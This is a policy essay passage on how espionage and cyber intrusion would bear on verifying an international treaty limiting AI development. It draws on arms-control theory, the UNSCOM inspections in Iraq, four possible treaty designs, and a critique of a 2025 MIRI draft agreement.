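Some strategists think spying between AI powers is useful as well as inevitable. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states will sabotage any rival project that might bring lasting dominance. Espionage comes first, because a saboteur has to know what to attack. Covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres could follow. They also favour inspections, which they compare to Open Skies, so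 that governments don't have to rely on espionage alone.

If a rival is prepared to sabotage a training run, a reading that proves where the run is taking place also gives the rival a target, which would worry any host.

### Enough openness, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has prevented many arms control agreements. In their model, one state monitors another that may secretly arm. The monitoring must be good enough to make cheating unattractive. Leaving out their adjustment for delayed rewards, the condition for this is:

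[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the cheating state can lose if the deal ends, G is its gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheating state's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

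Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If cheating has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the monitor must notice a third of unfinished attempts, and at 20 per cent it must notice seven in eight. This is a problem for an AI treaty, because the 100,000-chip hall in the earlier examples could finish a forbidden run in 29 days.

States can sometimes verify compliance well enough by spying alone. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships without any inspections, because the ships took years to build and spies could easily count them. Espionage helped make those treaties possible, and a promise to give it up would have weakened them.

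When spying isn't enough, the monitored state has to reveal enough to show it is complying, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions, and then no deal is possible.

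The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how careful design can limit what inspections reveal. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided it couldn't accept them on its own soil. The final design included a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. An on-site program that reported only whether a hall was training a model would work similarly.

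Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, calls what the sensor provided "demonstrable control", meaning that the host can limit what the other side collects and can confirm that the limit holds. A fixed camera gives the host more of this control than a human inspector does, because an inspector can look around and remember things. Simple meters should also give the host a lot of control, especially old models that both sides understand.

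They do much worse once the readings leave the building, because the rival won't reveal what its AI systems can infer from them. Vaynman therefore expected AI to make agreements less likely overall. In 2021, she also described AI systems as brittle and prone to strange mistakes. They have improved a great deal since then, so an analyst can infer more from the same readings, which makes her worry about inference more serious.

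Vaynman also argues that better satellites make agreements easier, because states will use satellites with or without a treaty, so signing one adds no new risk. This applies only partly to hacking. States would hack without a treaty too, but an intruder can copy a model or wreck a cluster, while a satellite can only photograph the facility from above.

Intrusion and telemetry would also make each other more revealing. Session readings could show a hacker which hall was training a model and when to break in, and a stolen job log could explain readings that would otherwise mean little. When writing the agreed measurement list, the host should therefore assume that its rival is also spying.

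Daley wants channels that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the host check what the observing state collected, kept and disclosed. He admits that nobody knows whether this can be done for AI data centres against a hostile state, and that such safeguards can't limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. He also describes a loop in which fear of spying makes the host share less, so the observing state becomes less certain and asks for more, which makes the host more afraid. Tolerated intrusion could make the loop worse, because an observing state that is refused more data can try to steal it.

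### The antennas in Iraq's monitoring system

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to verify that Iraq was giving up its missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. According to TIME, the inspectors turned from monitoring to spying when Iraq refused to cooperate.

UNSCOM also built a remote monitoring system that closely resembles the telemetry an AI treaty might use. According to Gellman, it eventually covered more than 300 weapons sites and research facilities. For three years, the system recorded camera footage and electricity use on tapes, which inspectors drove out to collect. From March 1996, relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio, with Iraq's consent.

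Gellman reported that the American technicians who installed and maintained this system were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the relay stations to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders. The messages were mostly about ordinary military business and had little to do with banned weapons. His sources said that UNSCOM's two successive heads, Rolf Ekeus and Richard Butler, knew nothing about the interception, although the CIA had told their American deputy.

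UNSCOM's leaders did approve a separate operation, in which inspectors used commercial scanners to listen to the radio messages of the Iraqi units that were hiding weapons evidence from them. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that those units belonged to Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces. Former inspector Scott Ritter said that the United States took over the operation in April 1998 and had largely automated it by July, according to a press report republished by the Global Policy Forum.

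The US government confirmed the scanner operation but not the hidden antennas. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that American spokesmen declined to discuss the antenna report directly, and that Ekeus, Butler and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing of such an operation. Ekeus doubted that the antennas existed, because Iraqi technicians were constantly taking the relay stations apart. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, and that no intelligence gathered for this purpose was used in efforts to overthrow Saddam.

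Gellman's account is fairly convincing because it is detailed and because officials who had flatly denied placing secret agents on UN teams would no longer repeat the denial. However, it rests on unnamed sources and documents he did not publish.

If he was right, the Iraqis had the equipment in their hands and still missed the antennas. The clues came instead from UNSCOM's own technical staff, who noticed unexplained bursts of radio transmission, and from an Iranian agent in Baghdad, who told Tehran that the Americans might be eavesdropping from the UN headquarters there. Britain intercepted the Iranian message and asked the NSA about it in May 1997, but got no explanation. The public learned of the antennas almost two years later.

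By then Iraq had shut the inspectors out, after American and British air strikes in December 1998, so the newspaper reports did not end the inspections, but they made it harder for UNSCOM to resume them. Russia was calling for UNSCOM to be abolished, and a UN panel recommended that it rely on UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, but inspectors didn't return to Iraq until November 2002.

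Coe and Vaynman think the fear of spying had damaged the inspections much earlier. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' demands would endanger the regime. Iraq mostly obstructed visits to his palaces and to the security office that both hid weapons programmes and protected him. The United States took this as a sign that he was still hiding something, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

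They conclude that, without this conflict between openness and safety, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. This seems too confident, because the United States also wanted to remove Saddam and might not have been satisfied with a clean report. But the case does show how a host with no banned weapons can behave like one that has them. An AI host that thought its telemetry was guiding foreign hackers might also withhold readings and look guilty.

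### Four ways to deal with intrusion in a treaty

States would probably keep spying under any AI treaty, so the practical question is whether the treaty could stop them from intruding into facilities they can already monitor. Negotiators could ban intrusion into declared facilities, ban it only on condition that access is granted, leave it unmentioned, or let an international body act on what spies find.

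| Design | Who gains most | How a breach would show | How it could collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on intruding into declared facilities | The state with more to steal or weaker defences | The host finds an intruder and has to prove who sent it | The host ends the sessions over a real or invented intrusion |
| Silence | The state with better hackers | Intrusion breaks no treaty rule, but tampering with the treaty's instruments might show up in an inspection | Each discovery leads the host to share less |
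| Ban that lapses if the host refuses access | A state that keeps its own halls open and wants protection for them | A refused session is obvious at once, but a secret intrusion is still hard to prove | The parties disagree about whether an outage was a refusal |
| International body that accepts intelligence | States with good spies, and innocent states that want to clear themselves | Inspectors follow up a tip | False tips or spies on the staff destroy trust in the body |

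Under a ban on intruding into declared facilities, the observing state would give up information that the remote-access sessions partly replace. It would be hard to decide where a facility ends, because an agency looking for a secret data centre would want to read the company's email, and the same email system might serve a declared hall. The treaty should therefore name the protected systems, such as the chips and the servers that schedule their jobs.

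The United States and China tried a narrower ban in 2015, when they promised not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. American officials later accused China of breaking the promise. Under an AI treaty, such an accusation could also give a cheating host an excuse to stop the remote access sessions. The treaty could address this by having a joint panel review the evidence while the sessions continue.

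A treaty that doesn't mention intrusion would be closest to what states have done before. Vaynman writes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included an intelligence component, which both sides quietly accepted. Without a ban, neither government has to make an accusation it can't prove, and a host that finds foreign software can't cite a treaty breach to justify refusing the next session. But the host can still respond by resisting every request for better measurements, and the treaty may slowly become useless as the technology changes.

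Hacking is a poor response to a host that closes a facility, because getting into a well-defended network may take months. The lapsing ban looks attractive because closure is visible, and in Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that shuts out its monitor before arming can expect an immediate response. But a state that had respected the ban would have no access to the network when the ban lapsed, and the host might finish a forbidden run before anyone got in. Only a state that had broken the ban by planting software in advance would be ready to act. A lapse would also leave the legal dispute over espionage unresolved. A faster penalty, such as a cut in chip exports, would make more sense.

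The fourth design openly uses espionage. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that the IAEA compares a state's reports about itself with the agency's own findings and other information, including what governments volunteer about each other. Intelligence from other governments helped prompt the agency's request for a special inspection in North Korea. A tip about a hidden AI cluster could similarly lead to a visit, and inspectors could confirm the suspicion or clear the host without anyone publishing how the tip was obtained.

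This would reward successful intrusion and give states a reason to get their agents onto the inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman think a third party could in principle reconcile openness with safety, if both sides trusted it. To earn that trust after UNSCOM, an AI body would need its own technicians. It should also accept intelligence from governments but give them only its conclusions, so that a government can't use a tip to obtain a rival's data.

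Of the four, the international body seems best for undeclared sites, where there are no sessions to protect. For declared halls, a narrow ban with a joint panel is worth trying, because it would at least give the host a procedure to follow when it finds an intruder. Neither would stop a government confident it wouldn't get caught.

### Hacking in the draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, provides for an international body but does not address intrusion or ban espionage. It relies heavily on the parties' intelligence services, and its definition of national technical means includes "cyber" capabilities.

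Article X bars parties from interfering with each other's national technical means or deliberately hiding activities from them, as the American–Soviet missile agreements did. This rule works well for satellites, which a host can leave alone, but ordinary security work on a computer network interferes with spying. If an engineer deleted Chinese spyware from an American training cluster, China could complain that the United States had broken the agreement.

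The rule protects only methods consistent with international law. Governments disagree about whether hacking qualifies, so the two sides could interpret the article in opposite ways. The drafters could avoid this by stating that a host may always remove foreign software from its systems.

Under the proposal, the agreement's technical body would also pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering it. Each country would run its own verification effort, building on its intelligence services. This gives the two governments as much evidence as possible but offers a host little protection against misuse. The governments might accept that risk if both had come to see superintelligence as a threat to everyone, as the proposal assumes, but probably not if they merely wanted to slow their competition.

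Credible information about a violation could lead to a challenge inspection. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours, with at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. But the agreement's executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China. China could therefore block an inspection prompted by an American tip about a hidden Chinese cluster, and the United States would then have to go back to relying on its own spies.
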